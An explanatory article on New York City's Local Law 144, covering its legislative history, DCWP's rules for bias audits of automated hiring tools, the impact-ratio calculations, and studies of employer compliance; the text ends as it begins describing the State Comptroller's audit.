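# New York City's Local Law 144 and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection

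## What does Local Law 144 require, and how did it come about?

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates the software that employers use to screen job applicants and employees seeking promotion. It bars an employer or employment agency from using an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year, the employer has published a summary of the results, and candidates who live in the city have received notice. An AEDT is, roughly, software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023.

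The audit checks for disparate impact, which means worse outcomes for one protected group than for another, whether or not anyone intended them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and ranking software sends 60 of the men but only 30 of the women on to an interview. This can happen even if the software has no data on applicants' sex, because it may favor a trait, such as an unbroken work history, that more of the men have. American discrimination law can hold an employer liable for such a gap, but the employer may avoid liability by showing that the job calls for the trait.

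### The agency in charge

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) writes the rules for Local Law 144 and enforces it. The City Council created the agency in 1969, when it passed a Consumer Protection Law against deceptive business practices and merged two older departments into a Department of Consumer Affairs. The agency gained an Office of Labor Policy & Standards in 2016, after the city's paid sick leave law, and took its present name in 2019. Its labor work now covers paid time off, work schedules and minimum pay for delivery workers. It also licenses more than 45,000 businesses in over 45 industries. In consumer cases, the commissioner can issue subpoenas, and the department can sue in state court if a company will not settle.

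DCWP had never handled hiring discrimination, which is the job of a separate city agency, the Commission on Human Rights. DCWP most likely received the law because the first version of the bill regulated the sale of a product, and consumer agencies ordinarily police sellers. The Council later moved the duty from the seller to the employer but left enforcement with DCWP. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), DCWP's commissioner at the time, told a Council committee that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, that it had received no new resources to fill the gap, and that the whole area "was and remains" outside its scope. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation advised DCWP on the rules.

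Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission during the Biden administration, became the department's commissioner early in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded its budget and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, counts algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their AEDTs now.

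### From a rule for sellers to a rule for employers

Laurie Cumbo, then the Council's majority leader, sponsored the bill, Int. 1894 of 2020, which reached the Council on 27 February 2020. National Law Review reported that it would have regulated the sale of tools that filter candidates. According to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring*, before selling a tool in the city, a developer would have had to show that it had undergone a bias audit in the previous year, offer the buyer a new audit every year at no extra cost, and provide the results.

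Civil rights groups welcomed the bill's aim but did not support it as drafted. In November 2020 eleven organizations, including the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Legal Aid Society and BetaNYC (2020), explained their objections in a letter to Cumbo, much of which concerned the audit. They feared that a vendor could comply with a pro forma internal review. They also argued that an audit before sale could not determine whether a tool would have a disparate impact, because that depends on who applies for a particular job, and only the employer has those data. There was also no agreed measure of disparate impact. Federal guidelines suggest comparing a group's selection rate with four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but courts have refused to adopt any single arithmetic measure.

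The eleven groups also wanted a penalty for selling or using a tool that turns out to be biased, and a private right of action, which would let applicants sue under the law itself. Without that right, they warned, even the best such law would be "little more than a dead letter".

In a February 2021 letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2021), 20 groups asked the Council to protect disabled applicants, citing an employment rate of about 34% for people with disabilities, compared with 79% for people without. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, which a dozen other groups signed, called the bill "a rubber stamp" for Silicon Valley and asked for a complete moratorium on AEDTs instead of audits. It also pointed out that a rule about sales would miss tools that companies such as Amazon build for themselves.

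The Council met some of these demands. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates the use of a tool rather than its sale, so it also covers software built in-house. The auditor must be independent, and the public as well as the buyer can see the results. But the law creates no private right of action and sets no penalty for using a tool that performs poorly in its audit.

The bill became narrower in two other ways. The first version covered tools that filter people for hire "or for any term, condition or privilege of employment", which could include pay and schedules; the enacted law covers only screening for hiring and promotion. The required testing also became narrower. The eleven groups had interpreted the audit as a check for compliance with the city's Human Rights Law, which covers age, disability and many other characteristics. The final text requires tests only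 for sex, race and ethnicity, the categories in a standard federal workforce report. Alexandra Givens, president of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fortune (2021) that this late change had watered down the bill so much that it effectively required employers only to comply with existing federal civil rights law.

The Council passed the bill on 10 November 2021 by 38 votes to 4. Mayor Bill de Blasio had issued a "message of necessity" that let members vote without the usual waiting period on a bill's final text. His office supported the bill, but it came back unsigned on 13 December, in the last weeks of his term. It still became law, because a New York City bill does so if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within thirty days.

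### Rules, hearings and two postponements

The statute left much for DCWP to define, including what a bias audit must calculate, and the rulemaking took longer than the law's timetable allowed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 September 2022 | DCWP publishes its first draft rules |
| 4 November 2022 | First public hearing, originally set for 24 October |
| 9 December 2022 | DCWP postpones enforcement to 15 April 2023 |
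| 23 December 2022 | DCWP publishes a second draft |
| 1 January 2023 | The law takes effect |
| 23 January 2023 | Second public hearing |
| 6 April 2023 | DCWP adopts the final rules and postpones enforcement again |
| 5 July 2023 | Enforcement begins |

The Council set the law's effective date as 1 January 2023. DCWP did not change that date but postponed enforcement, so the law was in force but unenforced for the first half of 2023. For the first three months of that year, employers also had no final rules to follow.

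DCWP attributed the first delay to the volume of comments, which filled more than 170 pages, according to *Happy Early New Year* (2022), a summary by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. Employers and vendors asked what to do if they had no demographic data, if a group was very small, or if a tool was new and had no record to audit. Some thought the proposed calculations were too crude and feared having to publish misleading figures. Others objected to the waiting period before a tool could be used.

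The hospital system NYU Langone pressed that last point in the second round of comments, which appear on the city's page for DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). It wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a single fiscal year, and that a ten-day wait would prolong staff shortages. It asked for an exemption for health care, but the final rules do not include one.

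DCWP held three roundtables in May 2023, one each for employers, civil and worker rights advocates, and auditors. It issued an FAQ on 29 June, six days before enforcement began. That FAQ is the clearest source for several of the law's practical limits.

### What an employer must do

**Audit.** An employer may use an AEDT only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. This applies even if the software only sorts résumés at the first stage and a person makes the final choice. DCWP's first draft would have treated anyone not involved in using or developing the tool as independent. The final rules also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for or has a material financial interest in the employer or the vendor. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, though one commenter urged it to regulate the auditing industry because auditors have clients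 to please.

The law sets no passing score for the audit. According to DCWP's FAQ, it "does not require any specific actions" based on the results, even if they seem to show a disparate impact. Other discrimination laws still apply, and employers have to work out for themselves what those laws require.

**Publication.** Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit in the employment section of its website, "in a clear and conspicuous manner". The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each demographic group, and the results for each group. It also gives the number of people assessed whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must post the tool's "distribution date" with the summary, meaning the day this employer began using the tool. It may instead provide a clearly labeled link to another site that has this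 information. The information must stay posted for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

**Notice.** At least ten business days before using an AEDT, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool, and which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. It can do this in the job posting, by mail or email, or in the employment section of its website. For employees up for promotion, a written policy can replace the website notice. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the agency revised its roundtable slides to clarify that the ten business days are counted back from the tool's use.

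Employers can avoid most of the delay from the waiting period by posting the notice on their website. The notice there need not name a particular job, and once it has been up for ten business days, the employer can use the tool on any vacancy, including one posted that morning. A hospital with thousands of openings therefore waits only once. But this also means an employer can meet the statute's duty to "notify each such employee or candidate" with just a standing paragraph on a careers page, which an applicant who arrives through a job board may never open.

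The notice must also explain how to request "an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation under other laws, if available". However, the final rules state that nothing in them "requires an employer or employment agency to provide an alternative selection process." An applicant can therefore ask for a person to read the application, but the employer can refuse. Disability law may separately require the employer to grant an accommodation. The FAQ's description of the notice mentions accommodations but not alternative selection processes.

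Candidates can find out what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from, and how long the employer keeps them. The statute lets the employer either post this information on its website or supply it within 30 days of a written request. The final rules appear stricter, since they list both the website disclosure and instructions for written requests as requirements. An employer may withhold information if disclosure would break another law or interfere with a law enforcement investigation, but it must explain why.

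### Which jobs, which candidates, and who answers for the tool

The law applies to AEDTs that employers and employment agencies use "in the city", a phrase the FAQ ties mainly to the job. A job counts if it is located at a New York City office at least part of the time, or if it is fully remote but associated with an office in the city. The law also covers employment agencies located in the city, and agencies elsewhere when they are filling a job that meets either test.

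The right to notice also depends on where the candidate lives. The statute requires notice only for a candidate or employee "who resides in the city" and contains no explanation for the limit. Someone in Jersey City who applies for a job in Manhattan therefore has no right to notice, although the employer must still have the tool audited and post the results publicly. The law requires neither notice nor an audit when a Brooklyn resident applies directly to an employer for a job in its Chicago office.

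Vendors, the target of the original bill, have no duties under the law. The prohibition applies to "an employer or an employment agency", and the FAQ confirms that the company that created a tool is not responsible for auditing it. A vendor may still hire an independent auditor and gather data from its customers, and several employers may rely on the same audit under certain conditions. This is often practical because one product may serve many companies. But if the vendor's audit lapses or never took place, the employer has broken the law.

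### Penalties and other remedies

The statute sets a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and each additional violation on the same day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later violation. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to give a required notice.

DCWP has set the penalty amounts within those limits. It proposed them in spring 2022, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* took effect on 5 August 2022 with the amounts unchanged. A first violation costs $375, a second $1,350, and a third or later one $1,500. Businesses that default pay more, $500 the first time and $1,500 the second. A violation counts as a repeat only if it occurs within two years of an earlier one.

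These are small sums for a large company, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project had predicted that the low penalties in the earlier draft would become a cost of doing business. But violations accrue daily, so 30 days of use without an audit would come to $44,000 at the statutory maximum, if each day after the first counts as a later violation. Missing notices could add more, because they count as separate violations.

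The city can seek penalties before an administrative tribunal, usually the Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings. Its lawyers can also ask a court to order an employer to comply.

Neither route compensates an applicant rejected by a biased tool. DCWP enforces the law's requirements for audits, summaries and notices, and refers discrimination claims to the Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's Human Rights Law. Local Law 144 does not limit the commission's authority or any existing right a candidate has to bring a civil action. A rejected applicant can therefore still sue for discrimination under city, state or federal law, and could cite the employer's published audit.

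## Which hiring tools are covered, and what does a bias audit measure?

Hiring software counts as an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) only if its score, classification or recommendation comes from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence and is used to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The statute excludes junk email filters, calculators, spreadsheets and databases, but does not define how much assistance is substantial. DCWP defined this in its rules, and its definition largely determines how many employers need an audit. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) reprints the statute with both drafts of the rules, the final text and the FAQ.

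### When software counts as an AEDT

Under the final rules, software substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

- relies on it alone and considers no other factor;
- gives it more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's own judgment.

A machine-learning tool that rejects applicants automatically is an AEDT because nothing else enters the decision. Whether a résumé ranker is an AEDT depends on how the employer uses it. If a recruiter gives the ranking and an interview equal weight, the employer needs no audit, because the ranking doesn't count for more than the interview. But if the ranking alone determined who got an interview, the employer has used an AEDT, since the law applies to screening at every stage.

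The law does not cover searches of a résumé bank, because DCWP's FAQ defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. An employer therefore needs no audit or notice to use software to find people and invite them to apply. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that this definition also leaves out targeted job advertising, which can determine who hears about a job.

Most of the argument over the rules concerned the three cases. *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) collects the letters DCWP received about its second draft. In its letter, the New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out that an employer could run two AEDTs, weight them equally, and avoid auditing either. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would describe every decision as holistic, with no dominant factor. The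 auditing company BABL AI wrote that vendors design most tools to assist recruiters and show the score next to other information, which lets an employer argue that the score was never the main factor. BABL AI stood to gain from a wider law, but Data & Society, a research institute that does not sell audits, reached the same view. Its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* argued that the definition would exclude most AEDTs on the market, and that people usually follow a computer's score even when told to use their discretion.

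The draft rule covered companies that use these tools with no human input, and also those that use a score that outweighs every other criterion. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the City Council's Committee on Technology, left out the second group when she called it "absurd" that the law might reach only the first. But it is difficult to establish whether a score outweighs the other criteria. Data & Society asked about a score that counts for 49% of a decision, and one that counts for 20% alongside eight other factors at 10% each. Read literally, the rule covers the 20% score, because it outweighs each of the others, and exempts the 49% score if a single other factor makes up the remaining 51%. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, noted that very few organizations measure such weights.

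Business groups also found the wording vague, though most of them wanted a narrower law. The Retail Council of New York State could not tell whether "weighted" meant a mathematical calculation. The US Chamber of Commerce asked DCWP to limit the definition to cases where an employer relies on the output alone. SHRM, the association of human resources managers, feared that the definition could still cover scheduling software, and also wanted an exemption for personality and skills tests. The software industry group BSA asked whether a company must keep records to prove that its recruiters do not rely solely on a score, and assumed that it need not. The final rules contain no such duty, so an employer can decide for itself that it has no AEDT without recording why.

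### How the drafts changed

DCWP's first draft, from September 2022, included output that an employer used "to overrule or modify" a conclusion. The December draft dropped "or modify", and the final rules also omit it. If a recruiter rates an applicant seven out of ten, then lowers the rating to five after seeing a poor score from the software, the first draft would have covered that software. The final rules probably do not, unless the lower rating reverses the decision. DCWP said it wanted to give the definition more focus. BSA welcomed the change, while Sanford Heisler Sharp asked DCWP to undo it. The Center for Democracy & Technology also criticized the deletion but wanted a broader definition than the first draft's. It asked DCWP either to leave "substantially assist" with its ordinary meaning or to cover any output that is an important or significant factor in a decision.

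The final rule defines machine learning more broadly than the drafts did. Both drafts counted a technique only if someone had refined the model with training and testing data or through cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting a model to part of the data and checking it against the rest. Credo AI warned that this requirement would exempt a tool that scores applicants by matching keywords in the résumé and the job description, because nobody trains or tests such a tool on data. DCWP removed the requirement and stated in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) that it did so to expand the definition's scope.

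However, DCWP kept the condition that a computer must at least partly identify the inputs and the weight given to each. Data & Society had asked DCWP to remove it, arguing that résumés are largely standardized before any software reads them and that hiring managers may set the weights by hand. The law therefore probably still doesn't cover a keyword matcher if a person chose its terms and weights, no matter how many applicants it rejects.

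DCWP revised the audit along with the definition:

| | September 2022 draft | December 2022 draft | Final rules, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that only modifies a conclusion | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Model must involve cross-validation or training and testing data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measure for tools that give scores | Average score | Share above the median | Share above the median |
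| Audit by uninvolved staff of the employer or vendor | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Groups under 2% of the data | No exception | No exception | Auditor may omit the impact ratio |

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

For a tool that moves people forward or sorts them into classes, the auditor starts with the selection rate: the number of people in a group whom the tool selects, divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group that does best. In the rules' own example, an employer screens résumés with a tool that selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, who have the highest rate. The calculation is:

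(170 ÷ 390) ÷ (412 ÷ 797) = 0.436 ÷ 0.517 ≈ 0.84

Black applicants advance at about 84% of the rate of white applicants. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of disparate impact, so this tool would pass. DCWP describes its calculations as consistent with those guidelines, but it did not adopt their threshold or any other. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.50 can therefore publish that figure and keep using the tool, subject to other discrimination laws.

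The ratio measures only the tool's effect on applicants, not that of the whole hiring process. Credo AI gave an example in which a tool and the people who review its choices each have an impact ratio of 0.81. Each passes the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio is 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66, which is below the threshold. Human reviewers may also correct a tool's bias, and the audit would not measure that either.

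The law firm Faegre Drinker, which advises employers, objected to including all applicants in the denominator. It argued that if a driving job requires a commercial license, many applicants may not have one, and counting them distorts the comparison. The final rules still divide by everyone who applied. This has a rationale, since a requirement can itself cause a disparate impact, but readers cannot tell from the published ratio whether a gap comes from a legal requirement or from how the software evaluates applicants.

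Some tools assign labels, such as leadership styles, and the auditor must then repeat the calculation for each label. The formula treats every label as favorable, so if a tool marks some people as unsuited to management, the group that gets this label most often receives a ratio of 1.00.

### From average scores to the median

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cutoff. DCWP's first draft had auditors divide each group's average score by the highest group's average. The final rules use the scoring rate instead, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. An invented case with four applicants in each group shows the difference:

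| | Group A | Group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 90, 90, 40, 40 | 60, 60, 40, 40 | |
| Average score | 65 | 50 | 0.77 |
| Share above the median of 50 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Share above a cutoff of 80 | 50% | 0% | 0.00 |

The groups are perfectly equal by the official measure in this example, but an employer that interviews only people who score above 80 will interview nobody from group B. Comparing the groups' average scores would have shown a difference.

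Comparing averages also has a serious flaw, because the result depends on the scale. If the vendor added 100 points to every score, the applicants' ranks and the scoring rate would stay the same, but the ratio of the averages would rise from 0.77 to 0.91. TruEra, a company that makes software for testing AI models, had recommended the median for this reason and was pleased to see DCWP adopt it. DCWP listed the change in its notices without explaining it.

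Specialists in hiring tests were less pleased with the new measure. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology wrote that the standard texts on adverse impact do not mention it and that courts do not commonly use it. The society mainly objected that the calculation ignores the cutoff an employer actually applies. The job site Indeed gave an example of this problem, using two groups with median scores of 50.8 and 48.5 but different spreads. Indeed put the impact ratio at 0.955 around the median and at 0.214 with a cutoff of 70. The 0.955 appears to be one median divided by the other, which is not quite the rule's formula, but the ratio can indeed drop at a high cutoff. In a comment on DCWP's rule page, the company Holistic AI likewise warned that scores clustered around two separate values can make the metric misleading, as they do in the invented case above.

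Credo AI proposed reporting the ratio at the 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles, because employers often choose from the top tenth of applicants. Auditors could calculate all four ratios from the same data. The job site Indeed preferred testing the cutoff that the vendor recommends or the employer uses. DCWP kept only the median, but it required employers to publish the number of applicants in each group and each group's scoring rate. These figures help readers judge how reliable a ratio is, but they don't show how the groups compare among the highest scorers.

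### Combined categories and very small groups

The auditor must calculate impact ratios separately by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women or Asian men. The combined, or intersectional, ratios can show a gap that doesn't appear in the broader ones. In the résumé example, the ratio is 0.85 for Native American applicants as a whole but 0.789 for Native American women, the only figure in the example below four-fifths.

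But that figure is based on 17 women, seven of whom the tool selected. If it had selected eight, the ratio would have been 0.90. The industrial psychologists called such results unstable and potentially misleading in either direction, and the Retail Council thought they were not useful to the public and did not indicate discrimination. BSA added that federal regulators do not require intersectional testing. Sapia.ai, which makes a chat-based interview tool, supported the combined categories but asked for a minimum sample, suggesting 30 people or, as an arbitrary figure, 2% of the total.

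DCWP's final rules let an auditor omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's size, its selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for the omission. In the résumé example, the 17 women are well under 2% of about 2,570 applicants, so the auditor could omit the one ratio that fails the four-fifths test, although a reader could still calculate it from the published rates.

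A percentage cutoff for excluding small groups offers little protection when the whole sample is small. The rules' second example concerns a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men and four women each make up 2.4% of the sample, too much to leave out. Three of the four men score above the median, which gives the men the top ratio of 1.00. If only two had, their ratio would have been 0.67. A tiny group with the highest rate can also distort every other group's ratio, because its rate is the denominator for all of them.

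### Whose data the auditor uses

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's real use on candidates. An auditor may use test data, which the rules define as any other data, only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP set no threshold for significance and left the decision to the auditor. It also set no standards for test data, which it said would leave room for good practice to develop. The published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and how the data were obtained or generated.

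Several employers can pool their records in one audit. An employer may rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The payroll company ADP supported this because separate audits of the same product would burden smaller businesses. But pooling can hide an employer's own results. According to DCWP's FAQ, the companies in a pool need not be hiring for the same kind of job. The industrial psychologists noted, however, that a tool may affect groups differently when it screens managers than when it screens sales staff. They also doubted that a "culture fit" score means the same thing at two companies, or that a model that keeps learning remains the same tool from one year to the next. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted auditors to use other companies' data only to fill gaps and to keep each employer's figures separate, but the final rules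 require neither.

Vendors and employers had the opposite worry, that they could not supply historical data at all. The Chamber of Commerce said that many different companies may hold the records and that sharing them raises privacy problems. SAP, the business software company, argued that the requirement favors employers that already have good records. Both wanted test data to be the normal choice, at least for audits that vendors commission. DCWP declined. In one of its examples, an employer with three years of statistically sufficient data may not use test data.

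Another difficulty is that employers cannot force applicants to state their race or sex. BSA described an employer with 1,000 applicants, of whom 750 answer, and argued that any ratio based on those 750 would be inaccurate. Statistical software can guess the missing answers, for instance from a person's surname and address, and Credo AI and Sapia.ai asked whether auditors could use such guesses. DCWP's FAQ says they cannot. Auditors must leave people of unknown race or sex out of the calculation, and the final rules added a duty to publish how many there were. Readers can learn from that count, which would be 250 in BSA's example, how much data is missing, but not whether the missing people fared any worse.

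### Who counts as independent

Under the September draft, a company's own staff could have conducted the audit if they had no part in developing or using the tool. The December draft barred them, along with anyone who had helped distribute the tool, and the final rules kept both changes.

ADP, BSA, Indeed and the Chamber asked DCWP to restore the earlier version. SAP proposed a model from financial regulation that would let employers choose between an internal audit team and an outside firm. Between them, these companies and groups argued that insiders understand the software better and that AI auditing lacked agreed standards, a professional body and enough practitioners. Indeed estimated that the country had about 200 qualified people and predicted a backlog that would force companies to switch tools off. The lack of standards is a fair complaint, but it applies equally to in-house auditors.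 ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI, considered the new definition an improvement and urged DCWP to go further by copying the rules for financial auditors.

The Partnership for New York City, which represents large employers, asked whether a consultant who already works for a company in another role could audit that company's tool. Neither the final rules nor the FAQ directly answers this question.

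### What the audit leaves out

The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. The New York Civil Liberties Union argued that DCWP could have required more, because the statute describes an audit that shall "include but not be limited to" testing for disparate impact on the listed groups. Data & Society wanted auditors to look for whatever bias a tool's inputs make likely. It cited journalists who found that a video-interview product changed its personality ratings when a candidate put on glasses or a headscarf, which could disadvantage people because of a disability or their religion.

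Such audits would need data that employers rarely have. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, cautioned that applicants may not want to disclose a disability, their religion or their sexual orientation. Missing data is a weaker reason for omitting age, because employers can often estimate it from a graduation date, though DCWP's ban on inferred data might prevent an auditor from using that estimate. DCWP kept to the federal reporting categories and described its calculations as a minimum, so an auditor may test for more but is not required to.

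The audit also does not check whether a tool can identify good employees. A program that chose applicants by coin flip would have an impact ratio close to 1.00 for every group, given enough applicants. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich* (2023), Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, described her team's tests of two products that infer personality from applicants' documents. Crystal frequently produced different profiles from the PDF and plain-text versions of the same résumé. Humantic AI produced different profiles from the same person's résumé and LinkedIn page. Stoyanovich asked DCWP to make auditors examine whether tools work, but the final rules do not require this.

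## Do employers comply, and does the city enforce the law?

Outsiders who want to know how many employers have posted the audit summaries and notices that Local Law 144 requires must search company websites one at a time, because DCWP keeps no public register of audits. Two research teams have done this.

### A search of 391 employers

For the first study, *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students from a Cornell lecture course to search as job seekers would. The researchers began with 568 employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates. They added the country's top 100 internship providers and the employers they had identified in a pilot search, removed companies far from New York, and drew 391 at random from the remaining 511. The sample therefore leans toward professional jobs. It also favors employers with audits, because the pilot had already found 14 of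 them.

After an hour of training, each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The searches ran from 24 October to 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. Students saved anything that might be an audit or a notice, and the researchers then discarded records that were neither, such as privacy policies and diversity reports. Only 31% of the records that students flagged as possible audits were audits. Consumer Reports also emailed the employers twice to ask what the team had missed, and found two more audits that way.

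| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a job open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had no job open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send to applicants by email.

The compliance rate cannot be calculated from the finding of 18 out of 391 (5%), because the law applies only to employers that use a covered tool, and nobody outside a company can see whether it does. Coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives the tool's output, so two companies can use the same product and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or is exempt from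 it.

They list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may have sent the notice privately, which the law allows, or posted the documents somewhere hard to find. It may be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding an audit it has paid for. In the last three cases, an employer that uses a covered tool is probably breaking the law.

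The 18 audits may also include some from employers the law does not cover, since a cautious company may publish an audit when it isn't required to. One employer posted its audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an AEDT. Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York City jobs.

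The study gives firmer evidence that the documents are hard to find. Students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. Employers had put these documents in page footers, careers FAQs and drop-down menus, although the law requires the audit summary to be "clear and conspicuous".

### Which results employers publish

Some employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so the 18 audits came to 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios. Nine of these were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which does not match; nine of 386 would leave about 98%.)

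Those results look good, but employers with bad results have a reason to keep them private. A low ratio on a public website could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city could fine an employer at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for not publishing its results, and a federal case can cost far more.

In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market have impact ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This is second-hand, and the auditors named no companies, but it is the most direct evidence of lawbreaking so far. A client that accepts that its tool is covered can't argue that the law doesn't apply, so it broke the law if it kept using the tool without posting the audit. Wright and colleagues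 also learned of an employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions.

### What 116 audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a second team, made up of six researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, tried to collect every audit it could find. They searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' sites periodically for about 18 months. They saved permanent copies because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports from 31 organizations, containing 116 audits, counting each tool and job position separately.

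About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may not be an AEDT, so the gap between the two figures does not show how many companies broke the law.

Once an employer has posted an audit, though, outsiders can check it against the rules. The researchers could not find the date of the tool's first use in 86% of the audits, although the law requires employers to publish it. Only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 were followed by one in 2024, but some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools and so would not have needed a new audit. At least one impact ratio was above 1 in 54% of the audits, which should be impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Auditors had generally interpreted the rules differently on which groups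 could be used for comparison.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, and none by sex alone. The 53% counts audits, whereas the Cornell study counted individual ratios and found nine low ones out of 386. An audit can contain 20 or more ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later sample.

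Even the ratios above 0.8 are uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers therefore calculated the highest and lowest ratio each group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.08.

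In the worst case, this method puts 70% of the ratios below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection to real applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results showed nothing about the tool. The researchers also found identical results in different employers' reports. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share results for tools from the vendor HireVue, all audited by DCI Consulting Group. The rules allow employers to pool data, so this may be legal, but a reader can't tell how many of the applicants were JetBlue's.

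### Employers that avoided the audit

About two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, searched for audits from the city's 20 largest employers and from auditors' listed clients, and found five. Interviews with lawyers and auditors help explain why there were so few. Paul White, an auditor at Resolution Economics, said that several clients had put their audits aside after DCWP adopted the final rules, because they believed people still played a large enough part in their decisions that the law did not apply. Other companies discussed switching the tools off for New York City jobs. Others may have reasoned that they could "publish" the results to active candidates only, although the statute requires the summary to be on the employer's website.

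The five audits also show why a small employer might hesitate to comply. Morgan Stanley's covered 263,064 applications and had no ratio below 0.90. The Hartford, an insurer, had a tool audited for two jobs with 140 and 136 applications, and some ratios for very small groups were as low as 0.33. Its auditor warned that such figures "may be volatile or meaningless", but the company still had to post them.

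Some employers stopped using the software. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that people had described dropping AI processes they already used (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*). Some of his clients worried that this would make their applicant pools less diverse, because firms in fields such as private equity have often recruited through alumni networks and word of mouth. There is no count of employers that dropped their tools. Doing so complies with the law, but someone searching an employer's website can't tell whether it dropped its tool or is hiding an audit.

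### The State Comptroller's audit

DCWP can settle these questions more easily than students can, because it can ask employers how they use a tool. The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, examined how well DCWP had done this between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed city officials, placed test calls and rechecked DCWP's reviews.

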